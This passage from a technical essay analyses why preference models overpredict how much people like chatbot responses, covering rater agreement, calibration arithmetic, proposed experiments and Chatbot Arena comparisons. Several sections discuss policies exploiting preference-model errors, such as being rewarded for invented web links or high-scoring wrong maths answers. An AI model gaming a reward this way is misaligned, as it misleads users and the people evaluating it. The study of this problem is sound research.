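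Even when real people judge the responses, the data always lag behind the policy. The last round's policy could exploit errors that no earlier policy's responses had revealed. Crowdworkers could judge its responses only once it existed, and a preference model trained on those judgements would become the target for another policy.

The gap in the 2022 experiment appeared in these refreshed models, so about five weeks of fresh data had not eliminated it. Bai and colleagues report no matching comparison for policies trained without the refresh, so it is unclear how much the refresh narrowed the gap.

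## Unreliable human ratings as the cause

The gap could also come from unreliable ratings by crowdworkers. If some workers pick without reading carefully, the better snapshot loses comparisons it should have won, and its Elo score comes out too low. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, because random picks pull the win rate towards 50% at any sample size.

### How often raters agree

Bai and colleagues checked about 320 comparisons from their test data and found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They called this poor compared with similar projects, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

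The researchers had not selected workers for the quality of their choices. They spot-checked how sophisticated and varied each worker's conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so low agreement did not reliably indicate bad work.

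Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and the researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

| Raters | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | Chatbot responses | 63% |
| Researchers and hired raters (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 77% |
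| Researchers with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% |
| Hired raters with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | Training data | 72% |
| Hired raters with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries of news articles | 67% |

These figures depend heavily on which pairs people compare. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to two pairs of summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' data. The 22 raters split evenly on one pair but all preferred the same summary in the other. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement mostly reflects how much the two texts differ in quality.

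The answer options also affect how often raters agree. In *TaP* (2025), where raters could also declare a tie, they agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of responses. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but gave opposite verdicts just 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas.

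Low agreement between raters doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. If each rater has a probability p of choosing the more popular response, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 80%, they agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a p of about 75%, whether raters chose the less popular response out of carelessness or because they preferred it.

### Noise that the scores already contain

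Careless ratings don't make a calibrated preference model overestimate how often people choose a response if workers are equally careless in the training data and the live test. Suppose careful workers would choose a response 83% of the time, but 10% of all picks are random, which lowers the figure to 80%. A calibrated model trained on those picks predicts 80%. Equally careless workers in the live test also choose the response 80% of the time, which matches the prediction.

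The 63% figure explains little by itself, because the helpfulness model was very well calibrated on the same data. The preference model also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, so the workers' choices must have followed patterns the model could learn.

Random picks open a gap only if they are more common in the test than in the training data. With p for the predicted win rate and e for the share of extra random picks,

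observed win rate = (1 − e) × p + e/2

The table applies this arithmetic to 10% extra random picks. It doesn't describe any measured result.

| Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Predicted Elo lead | Observed Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 70 | 63 |
| 80% | 77% | 241 | 210 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 512 | 392 |

Random picks by raters shrink a model's measured lead only modestly, except when the predicted lead is near the top of the scale. To halve a predicted lead of 241 points, 44% of the picks would have to be random, in addition to any randomness in the training data. Extra carelessness could therefore contribute to a large gap between predicted and measured leads, but it is unlikely to cause one alone.

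A developer can also create this mismatch by cleaning the training data with majority votes. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three raters matched the researchers' verdict 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single raters. If single raters choose a response 80% of the time, the majority of three chooses it 90% of the time. A preference model trained on majority verdicts would then predict a lead of 374 Elo points, while the lead calculated from single raters' choices would be 241.

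Removing unreliable ratings can also make a preference model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor trained preference models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of rater agreement. The most accurate model was trained on a range of pairs, from easy to disputed, and the least accurate on only the most disputed pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence judgments, or raters who often disagreed with others, did not help.

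### Ordinary disagreement in the four curves

Ordinary disagreement can still affect one step of the 2022 experiment. The ranking curve always counts the higher-scoring response as the winner, even if the preference model gave it only a 55% chance of winning. Crowdworkers sometimes choose the lower-scoring response, as a calibrated model predicts, so the win rates from their choices are closer to 50%.

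Suppose a perfectly calibrated preference model scores a snapshot from late in training against the original chatbot, and that the snapshot's lead is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1.6.

| Basis of the rating | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 73% | 174 |
| Preference model's picks | 73% | 176 |
| Crowdworkers' picks | 67% | 120 |

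Switching from scores to rankings changes almost nothing, as in the 2022 experiment, and the human rating is still more than 50 points lower. The remaining gap to the human curve in that experiment could therefore appear without any error by the preference model or extra carelessness by the workers. How much of the gap arose this way depends on how widely the leads varied, which Bai and colleagues do not report.

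### A changing workforce

Bai and colleagues warn that their group of crowdworkers changed during the project. They expected worker quality to have improved, which would make the gap harder to explain. If 10% of the picks in the training data were random and none in the live test were, the preference model would underestimate the lead. Where it predicted a win rate of 80%, or 241 Elo points, the live test would show 83%, or 280 points.

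Other changes could have made the later picks noisier. Bai and colleagues noticed that choosing between responses became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied most of the data, were paid per task, which rewarded speed. But they were paid the same way while producing training data, so the pay matters only if they rushed more when the choices got harder.

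Stiennon and colleagues guarded against such changes by including comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If the raters' standards had shifted, the win rate should have shifted too, but it stayed roughly constant. This check can detect changes in raters' average preferences, but it could miss growing carelessness if raters liked the two kinds of summary almost equally, because random picks barely move a win rate that is already near 50%.

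### Dropping unsure choices

Leaving out unsure choices pushes win rates away from 50%. If u is the share of unsure choices and p is the win rate without them, counting each unsure choice as half a win gives a win rate of (1 − u) × p + u/2. This is the same formula as for random picks, so dropping unsure choices has the same effect on the win rate as removing that many coin flips.

Bai and colleagues dropped unsure choices from both the training data and the live test. The preference model learned how often people choose a response when they have a preference, and the test measured the same thing, so the effect of dropping unsure choices largely cancels out. If they had dropped these choices only from the training data, the preference model would have overestimated the win rate. It would also overestimate the win rate if workers marked themselves unsure when labeling the training data but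 guessed during the test.

The effect doesn't cancel completely, because the average score still includes the prompts on which workers would be unsure. Suppose the two snapshots' responses score equally on 20% of prompts, and workers are unsure about all of those. On the rest, the late snapshot leads by 1.39 units and wins 80% of the time. Its mean lead over all prompts is 1.11 units, which predicts a lead of 193 Elo points, but the human rating excludes the unsure choices and gives 241. The remaining effect makes the prediction too low, whereas Bai and colleagues found it was too high.

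### Asking the same people twice

People may disagree about which response is better because their tastes differ or because they rate inconsistently. Asking the same person to compare the same two responses again separates these causes, but few studies of AI responses have done so.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

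| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

By the earlier formula, a person who chose their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time. These participants agreed with themselves about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other on news summaries. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent, although the tasks were very different and ten people are a small sample. The result also supports discarding the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, because participants repeated slight preferences barely more often than chance.

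*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also repeated pairs after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and reported high consistency. But its raters judged how similar the responses were, and people may be more consistent about that than about which response they like better.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty online workers compared AI responses, and four times for each worker, the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Thirty-nine of the 50 noticed none of the swaps, and many went on to justify a response they had turned down. This suggests that many of them had no strong attachment to what they chose, but it doesn't show that their original choices were random, because people can have a real preference and still fail to notice a swap.

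Individual choices can be this unsteady even when the totals are stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each. The reliability, where 1 means the halves agree perfectly, was 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. But random picks pull the win rates in both halves towards 50% by the same amount, so high reliability doesn't rule out this error.

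### Ratings that depend on the rater's state

Averaging ratings would also fail to remove a shift that affects many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause such a shift, because raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

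In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the chance of choosing such a response by 15 percentage points. This raises the overall win rate by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, adds about 0.12 to the score, or 21 Elo points. Training can magnify this small bias. In their formula for an ideally trained policy, a score advantage of d multiplies the odds of writing the favoured response by exp(d/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 more than triples the odds. Bai and colleagues used a far weaker penalty, which would have barely limited such a bias.

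Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and have not measured the effect. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they cite no direct evidence that strain changes how people choose between AI responses. The most direct test they propose would check whether raters favour supportive responses more after longer exposure to distressing material, but it requires records that only the companies hold.

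Such a bias would create a gap only if it were stronger in the training data than in the live test. That is possible in the 2022 project. Bai and colleagues warned workers that provoking harmful responses could expose them to upsetting content, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Some helpfulness comparisons may therefore have come from people who had just read disturbing text. The project collected about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons early on and none in its final five weeks, so later workers may have had less exposure. Nobody has tested whether this exposure affected workers' choices.

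### Choice and considered endorsement

Even a consistent, attentive worker may choose a response that they would reject after checking it. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although clicking a link would have exposed the problem. The researchers had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", and their detailed instructions asked workers to check specific claims and warned that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites.

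A preference model trained on such choices can correctly predict that people will pick the response with the dead link, but people's picks can differ a lot from the ones they would endorse after clicking the links. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how difficult the pair was, and about 95% of the time after discussing it. Some may have given way to a colleague, but others had probably noticed something they had missed.

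The human rating could be too high if workers don't check every claim and link. Suppose they choose a late snapshot over the original chatbot in 75 of 100 comparisons. If they checked everything, they might switch to the original in 12 of those comparisons and to the snapshot in 2 of the others. The snapshot's win rate would fall to 65%, and its lead from 191 Elo points to 108. A preference model that predicted 75% would look perfectly accurate in the live test, even though it would have rewarded the policy for inventing links.

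## Experiments that would tell the causes apart

Bai and colleagues call crowdworkers' comparisons of snapshots a rigorous way to study robustness. Such comparisons measure the gap, but several causes can produce a gap of the same size. To tell the causes apart, a developer has to change one thing at a time: the conversations, the judge, the pair of snapshots or the care workers take.

### The missing human ratings

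Measuring the effect of the conversations requires an experiment with four cells. The original chatbot and one late snapshot respond both to held-out prompts and in live conversations, and the preference model and people judge the responses in each setting. Suppose the late snapshot's lead in Elo points is as follows (these numbers, and the sums based on them below, are invented).

| Judge | Held-out prompts | Live conversations |
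|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 330 | 250 |
| People | missing | 200 |

The 2022 experiment lacked the same cell, and its value decides how to read the drop from 330 to 250.

| People's lead on held-out prompts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 330 | The preference model is right on held-out prompts, and people really do like the late snapshot less in live conversations |
| 280 | The preference model overestimates by 50 points in both settings, and the change of conversations costs the snapshot 80 points with either judge |
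| 200 | People like the snapshot equally in both settings, and the preference model overrates it by 130 points on held-out prompts |
| 150 | People like the snapshot more in live conversations, and the preference model overrates it by 180 points on held-out prompts |

A result of 200 or below would be evidence against the conversations being the cause, because people's preference would not have shrunk in the live test. The drop between the first two curves of 2022 would then suggest errors by the preference model. A result of 330 would indicate that the preference model was accurate on held-out prompts, but would not explain its 50-point error in live conversations.

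To fill the missing cell, the developer shows workers an existing conversation and asks them to choose between one new response from each model. The policy must never have trained on these prompts. These workers judge answers to someone else's request, while workers in the live test judge answers to their own. To check whether this difference affects the ratings, a second group of workers could read the saved live conversations and choose between the same responses. If they favor the late snapshot by the same margin as the original workers did, the human ratings in the two settings are comparable.

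A variation tests whether it matters which model wrote the earlier turns. Both models answer the same final request twice, once after a history written by the original chatbot and once after one written by the late snapshot. If people give the late snapshot the same lead both times, a shared history can't explain why the lead narrows, and the difference more likely comes from what workers ask for.

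### What yes-or-no picks discard

In the third of the four curves, the higher-scoring response counts as the winner no matter how small the difference in scores, so even a perfect preference model can appear to make errors.

Suppose the late snapshot's lead has a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example of averaged scores. If the preference model is calibrated, its probabilities and people's choices both give a lead of 108 Elo points. The late snapshot has the higher score on 69% of prompts, so counting the model's picks gives 140 points, an apparent error of 32.

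The size of this false error depends on how much the leads vary. The table shows the calculation in Elo points for a mean lead of 1 unit.

| Standard deviation | From picks | From averaged probabilities | False error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 147 | 143 |
| 2 | 140 | 108 | 32 |
| 3 | 93 | 82 | 11 |

The false error is largest when one snapshot consistently scores higher. If the late snapshot led by just 0.1 units on every prompt, it would win every comparison by score, although people would choose it only 52% of the time.

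Close pairs like these are common. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a language model judge's own probabilities left 43% of pairs uncertain.

A better third curve would average the predicted probabilities. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, do this when they estimate win rates with preference models. Anyone with the 2022 preference model and the recorded conversations could draw this curve without collecting new human choices.

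### The gap as a sum of three steps

With averaged probabilities, the gap between the naive prediction and the human rating splits into three parts:

gap = (naive prediction − preference model on held-out prompts)
+ (preference model on held-out prompts − preference model on live conversations)
+ (preference model on live conversations − people on live conversations)

The top line is the error from averaging scores before converting them, the middle line is the effect of the conversations, and the bottom line is the effect of the judge. If the naive prediction in the invented example is 400 points, the 200-point gap splits into 70, 80 and 50 points, respectively.

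These shares depend on the order of the steps. The formula changes the conversations first, with the preference model still as the judge, so it attributes 80 points to the conversations whatever the missing human rating is. A developer could instead switch to human judges on the held-out prompts first, then change the conversations.

| People's lead on held-out prompts | Judge, then conversations | Conversations, then judge |
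|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0 + 130 | 80 + 50 |
| 280 | 50 + 80 | 80 + 50 |
| 200 | 130 + 0 | 80 + 50 |

The two orders give the same result only if the preference model's error is the same in both settings. If the results differ, the developer should report both, because no single percentage describes how much of the gap the conversations caused. Bai and colleagues used one order to conclude that the conversations explain a significant proportion of the gap.

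The judge's share of the gap also depends on the unit. Converting the three steps from Elo points to win rates changes them from 70, 80 and 50 points to 3.9, 6.2 and 4.8 percentage points, which raises the judge's share from 25% to 32%.

The judge's share can still combine several causes, and each needs a test of its own.

### Comparing the ends of a chain

To test whether leads add up, a developer can take five snapshots from one training run and have people compare each with the next, and the first with the last, on the same prompts.

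Suppose people choose the later snapshot 62% of the time in all four neighbouring pairs. Each of these leads is 85 Elo points, and the four add up to 340. If people choose the last snapshot over the first about 88% of the time, the direct lead matches the sum, and the explanation fails for this training run. If they choose it only 84% of the time, the direct lead is 288, which is 52 points less than the sum.

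A shortfall alone would not prove that the scores of individual responses fail to add up, because win rates are averaged over prompts, and averaging can shrink one large lead more than several small ones. For example, if snapshot B's lead over A has a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1, and C's lead over B is independent with the same mean and standard deviation, each lead comes to 147 points, or 294 together. C's lead over A then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4, which gives about 260 points. That is 34 points short of the sum, although the scores add up exactly on every prompt.

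The developer can estimate this harmless part by averaging the preference model's probabilities on the same pairs. The shortfall in people's choices would support Bai and colleagues' explanation only if it were larger than this estimate.

The same data can help explain a larger shortfall. The developer compares pairs with equal score differences, some from neighbouring snapshots and some from the two ends of the chain. If people are more decisive about the neighbours, the cause is probably the similarity of near-copies, since random picks would affect both kinds of pair equally.

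The test should report every pair separately instead of fitting one rating per snapshot, because a fitted rating gives more weight to the pairs that workers compared most often. A developer who needs a single rating can use the correction described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which divides each comparison's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. A comparison with a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen then counts five times as much as one with a 1 in 2 chance.

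### A reliability curve for the policy's own responses

Workers compare the late snapshot's responses with the original chatbot's on held-out prompts. Any errors the preference model makes on optimised responses should show up in a reliability curve based on these new choices.

The usual form of the curve would be a poor choice here because it can hide a bias toward one model. Bai and colleagues plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response, whichever model wrote it. Suppose the preference model overrates the late snapshot by 0.5 units in every pair. When the snapshot scores 1 unit higher than the original chatbot, people choose the snapshot 62% of the time instead of the predicted 73%. When it scores 1 unit lower, people choose the original chatbot 82% of the time instead of 73%. If both cases are equally common, people prefer the higher-scoring response 72% of the time,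 so close to the predicted 73% that the curve looks almost perfect.

The developer should therefore always subtract the original chatbot's score from the late snapshot's. The table shows how often people would choose the late snapshot under different faults. These figures are also calculated.

| Late snapshot's lead in score | No fault | Snapshot overrated by 0.5 units | All differences 1.5 times too large | 10% extra random picks |
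|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 93% | 93% |

If people choose the late snapshot's response in clearly fewer than half of the pairs with equal scores, the preference model overrates that snapshot's responses. Random picks can't explain this result, because they push win rates towards 50%. Exaggerated score differences do the same, so they are harder to tell apart from random picks.

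If the points fall on the line at every score difference, that would be evidence against errors on optimised responses. The developer should also check high-scoring pairs separately. As a control, the same workers should judge pairs in which the original chatbot wrote both responses. If the curve is accurate for those pairs but too high for the late snapshot's, the cause is unlikely to be that the workers became less careful in general.

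Tasks with checkable answers can be graded without human judges. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They used an openly available preference model to pick the highest-scoring of n responses. As n grew, the average score of the chosen response kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

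The problems stayed the same and no person judged the answers, so neither different conversations nor careless workers can explain the divergence. The divergence shows that choosing answers by score can favour wrong ones. But correctness is only part of what people like in a chatbot's response, so we can't use the result to calculate how much preference models overestimate people's liking for the answers.

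### Showing the same pairs again

Careless picks cause an overestimate only if they are more common in the live test than in the training data. A developer can check this by mixing old pairs into the current workers' tasks. The old pairs should come from test data on which the preference model was well calibrated.

If the preference model predicts that workers will choose the higher-scoring response in 80% of a set of pairs, and the current workers do so, extra carelessness is not a problem on those pairs. If they picked at random on an extra 10% of pairs, the figure would fall to 77%. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is just enough to detect the difference. The test is more sensitive on easy pairs. Where the prediction is 98%, the same carelessness lowers the figure to 93%, and 300 pairs are enough for a standard error of 0.8 points.

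Workers might still judge the old pairs carefully and rush through long live conversations. To check this, the developer should also show workers some of their own live pairs again after a few days, with the responses in reverse order. If workers often change their choices, they may have guessed the first time, or the responses may just have been close. The developer should therefore repeat training pairs with similar predicted probabilities in the same way. If workers repeat their choices equally often on both kinds of pair, extra carelessness in the live test is unlikely to be a cause.

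Once the developer has an estimate of the share e of extra random picks, a formula removes their effect:

corrected win rate = (observed win rate − e/2) / (1 − e)

In the invented example, people's picks in live conversations give a lead of 200 points, which is a win rate of 76%. If an extra 10% of those picks were random, correcting for them would raise the win rate to 79%, or 229 points. Carelessness would then account for 29 of the 50 points between the preference model's lead and the lead from people's picks.

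### How many choices the tests need

For n independent choices and a win rate of p, the standard error of an Elo lead is approximately

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

At a win rate of 65%, an Elo difference estimated from 1,000 choices has a standard error of about 12 points and a 95% interval of about 23 points either way. A developer needs about 5,300 choices to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

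Collecting data for the missing cell is feasible by this standard. At a gap of 330 points, 1,000 choices give a standard error of about 16 points, which is small enough to tell the four possible results apart.

The chain test needs far more data because the errors of the links accumulate. Even with 5,000 choices, split equally among the four neighbouring pairs and the direct comparison, the difference between the sum of the four leads and the direct lead has a standard error of 27 points. The example's 52-point shortfall would be slightly less than two standard errors.

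These figures hold only if choices are independent, but crowdworkers make several in each conversation. If choices come in groups of m, with a correlation of r between choices in the same group, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1) × r). With four choices per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 12 points to 15. The increase can be larger when there are few workers. If 20 workers make 50 choices each, a correlation of only 0.05 between choices by the same worker raises the standard error to 21 points.

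*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling of the same item. A developer can limit the problem by recruiting more workers and taking fewer choices from each conversation. Otherwise, the calculation should treat each worker's choices as a group.

Even large public platforms can collect too few choices to rank models precisely. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

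### Correcting many scores with a few human choices

A developer can use a preference model's scores to stretch a small human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method. The preference model scores a large set of pairs, and people judge only a small random sample. With f for the predicted probability that people will choose the late snapshot, and Y for the human choice (1 if they do, 0 if they don't),

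win rate = average of f over the large set − average of (f − Y) over the small sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the subtracted average the rectifier. It measures how much the preference model overestimates the win rate. For example, suppose the average prediction is 80% on 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the average prediction is 79%, but people choose the late snapshot 70% of the time. The rectifier is 9 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 71% and the lead falls from 241 Elo points to 156.

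The correction works even if the preference model is poor, but a poor model saves few human choices. With n human choices and N pairs in the large set, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

Scoring more pairs shrinks only the part that contains N. The part that contains n stays large unless the preference model predicts individual choices well.

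*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of unhelpful predictions, so the method is essentially never worse than using the human choices alone. Zhou and colleagues apply a similar weight to comparisons of two chatbots and show that the share of human choices saved equals the square of the correlation between the predictions and the choices.

They measured this correlation on 33,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena. Each of three openly available preference models would have reduced the number of human choices needed by 8% to 12%. After further training on human choices about other chatbots, the reduction reached 25% for one of them. By the same formula, a 12% reduction corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35.

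Better judges may not change this by much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that using a language-model judge won't beat collecting twice as much human data, and they found even smaller savings in practice.

Sargent and colleagues describe a method that lets a platform favour cheaper comparisons while keeping the same precision. They report cost reductions of up to 53%, though their experiments used synthetic data. They also prove that with an imperfect judge, the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random.

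Two conditions of this correction matter for the 2022 gap. The preference model must not have trained on the human choices in the small sample, or it will look more accurate than it is and the rectifier will be too small. The small sample must also come from the same kind of conversation as the large set, so human choices on held-out prompts can't correct a forecast for live conversations.

The method is therefore most useful for the missing cell, where a developer can generate thousands of extra response pairs without involving people. It helps less in the live test, where workers already choose a response at every turn.

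For best-of-n, Schweisthal and colleagues found a way to use human ratings of the original model's responses. They weight each rating by how much more likely best-of-n is to show that response than the original model is. If a share u of the original model's responses score lower, the weight is n × u^(n − 1). With 16 responses, a top-scoring response gets a weight of almost 16, while one in the middle of the range gets a weight near zero. The same ratings can be used for every value of n, but the information they provide falls quickly as n grows. By this formula, 1,000 ratings provide about as much information as 120 equally weighted ones when n is 16, and about as much as 30 when n is 64.

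## How large the gap is in practice

Bai and colleagues plotted the gap between their preference model's scores and crowdworkers' choices but gave no figures for it. Other studies include enough data to estimate the gap for different preference models and chatbots. The estimates range from almost nothing for some chatbots to nearly 290 Elo points for one that had gone through an extra round of preference tuning. Some of these studies compare scores with human choices, while others use a second model or a program in place of people.

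### Summaries under increasing optimisation

The best human evidence on how the gap grows comes from a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied the weight of the KL penalty, so that some policies stayed close to the original model and others moved far away. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Because the human-written summaries had an average score of zero, a policy's mean score can be converted directly into a predicted win rate.

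Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the preference model predicted, and eventually they tended to like higher-scoring policies less. Shrinking the scores could in principle have corrected the overestimate before that point, but not afterwards, because the scores then put the policies in the wrong order.

The most heavily optimised policies had moved very far from the original model. One had a KL divergence of 250 on summaries that were supposed to stay under 48 tokens. That is more than 5 per token, so the policy made a typical token in its summaries about 180 times more probable than the original model did. Bai and colleagues typically saw KL divergences below 100 with responses of up to 128 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues ran this test with an earlier preference model than the one behind their main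 results.

People liked the summaries from their main policies. They preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned from examples. When both summaries came from trained policies, the preference models still agreed with people's choices 62% of the time. ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with people about 57% of the time on ordinary summaries but only about 50% of the time on these, which is no better than chance. A preference model can therefore still be useful for judging a trained policy's responses, although enough optimisation can make its scores misleading.

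### Predicted win rates and Chatbot Arena votes

*CHARM* gives the most direct figures, because it compares predicted win rates with those implied by chatbots' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena. For each pair of chatbots, the researchers scored both responses to every prompt, converted each difference into a probability and averaged the probabilities. This avoids the error that comes from averaging scores before converting them. They report the result as a mismatch degree:

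mismatch = |predicted win rate − Arena win rate| / max(Arena win rate, 1 − Arena win rate)

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had an Elo score of 1216 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had 1272, so Arena visitors should choose the Gemma chatbot about 42% of the time. For one preference model from the Skywork series, the mismatch was 0.639. Multiplying this by 0.58, the larger of the two Arena win rates, gives an error of 37 percentage points. The preference model therefore predicted that Gemma would win 79% of the time, even though people liked it slightly less than GPT-4o-mini.

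The table converts all five preference models' mismatches in the same way and rounds Elo points to the nearest ten. The mismatch degree has no sign, so the conversion treats every error as an overestimate, which matches the researchers' description of this chatbot as over-valued.

| Preference model | Mismatch | Predicted win rate | Arena win rate | Overestimate in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
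| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 79% | 42% | 290 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 74% | 42% | 240 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% | 42% | 230 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 71% | 42% | 220 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | 0.162 | 51% | 42% | 70 |

These figures are close to the worst case. The researchers chose this pair because it had the largest mismatch of all the pairs in which they compared a chatbot with GPT-4o-mini. The same Skywork model did much better on other pairs.

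| Chatbot compared with GPT-4o-mini | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 0.639 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 |

For the two Llama chatbots, the error was only 2 or 3 percentage points, and it could have been in either direction. SimPO's developers started from Gemma-2-9b-it, so their extra round of preference tuning roughly quadrupled the error. Preference tuning doesn't always have this effect, because the Llama chatbots, like most released chatbots, have had some too.

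The preference model's errors on the SimPO chatbot's optimised responses are a simpler explanation for the gap than the difference in prompts. The predictions used 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and Arena visitors asked different questions, which could explain part of the gap. But all the chatbots answered the same prompts, and the predictions for the Llama chatbots were nearly right. To explain the gap, the AlpacaEval prompts would have to favour the SimPO chatbot in particular.

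The Arena win rates also assume that leads add up, because they are calculated from Elo scores, not from votes between the two chatbots. In Bakshi and colleagues' Llama example, the same assumption caused an error of about 4 percentage points, far less than the 37-point gap. Using later Arena ratings for the two chatbots would raise the human win rate only from 42% to 45%.

*CHARM* also reports the mismatch by topic for the same pair. It was largest on factual questions, at 0.894, and smallest on mathematics and reasoning, at 0.322. If the researchers used the chatbots' overall Arena ratings for every topic, some of this difference could come from visitors liking the SimPO chatbot more on some topics than others.

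### Correcting the scores with Arena ratings

To correct the overestimate, the researchers added a constant to all the SimPO chatbot's scores, chosen so that its average predicted win rate matched the Arena's. They used the adjusted scores to decide which response should win on 20,000 prompts, then trained the preference model further on those choices. The Skywork model's mismatch fell from 0.639 to 0.03, an error of less than 2 percentage points.

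Training on actual votes worked less well. After further training on about 55,000 Arena comparisons, the mismatch was still 0.459, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 69%. The preference model's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test, also dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers suggest that the votes included too few comparisons involving the overrated chatbot. Ratings combine results against many opponents, so they can correct an error even when few direct votes reveal it.

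The 0.03 figure comes from a favourable test, since the correction used the same two chatbots. However, predictions also moved closer to the Arena win rates for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which the researchers had left out of the correction. A developer still needs human ratings of the overrated chatbot to make the correction, so it can't replace a human test of a new policy. It also shifts all of a chatbot's scores equally, although the mismatch varied widely between topics.

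The correction reversed some apparent style preferences. Emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones before the correction, and 0.61 times as often after it. The reversal doesn't show that emojis caused the overrating, because the correction made the SimPO chatbot lose more often, which would make any habit of that chatbot less common among the winners.

### Fresh votes on newly trained chatbots

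In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) directly tested how much people like a policy trained with a given preference model, which Arena ratings of existing chatbots don't show. For this experiment, which underlies LMArena's benchmark, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and scored the responses with nine preference models. For every prompt, they paired each preference model's top response with one from a random position in its ranking.

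They then trained one copy of the chatbot on each preference model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method makes the preferred responses more probable and the others less probable, without generating new responses during training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine new chatbots and three existing ones.

The starting chatbot received a score of 1178. The table converts the other scores into win rates against it.

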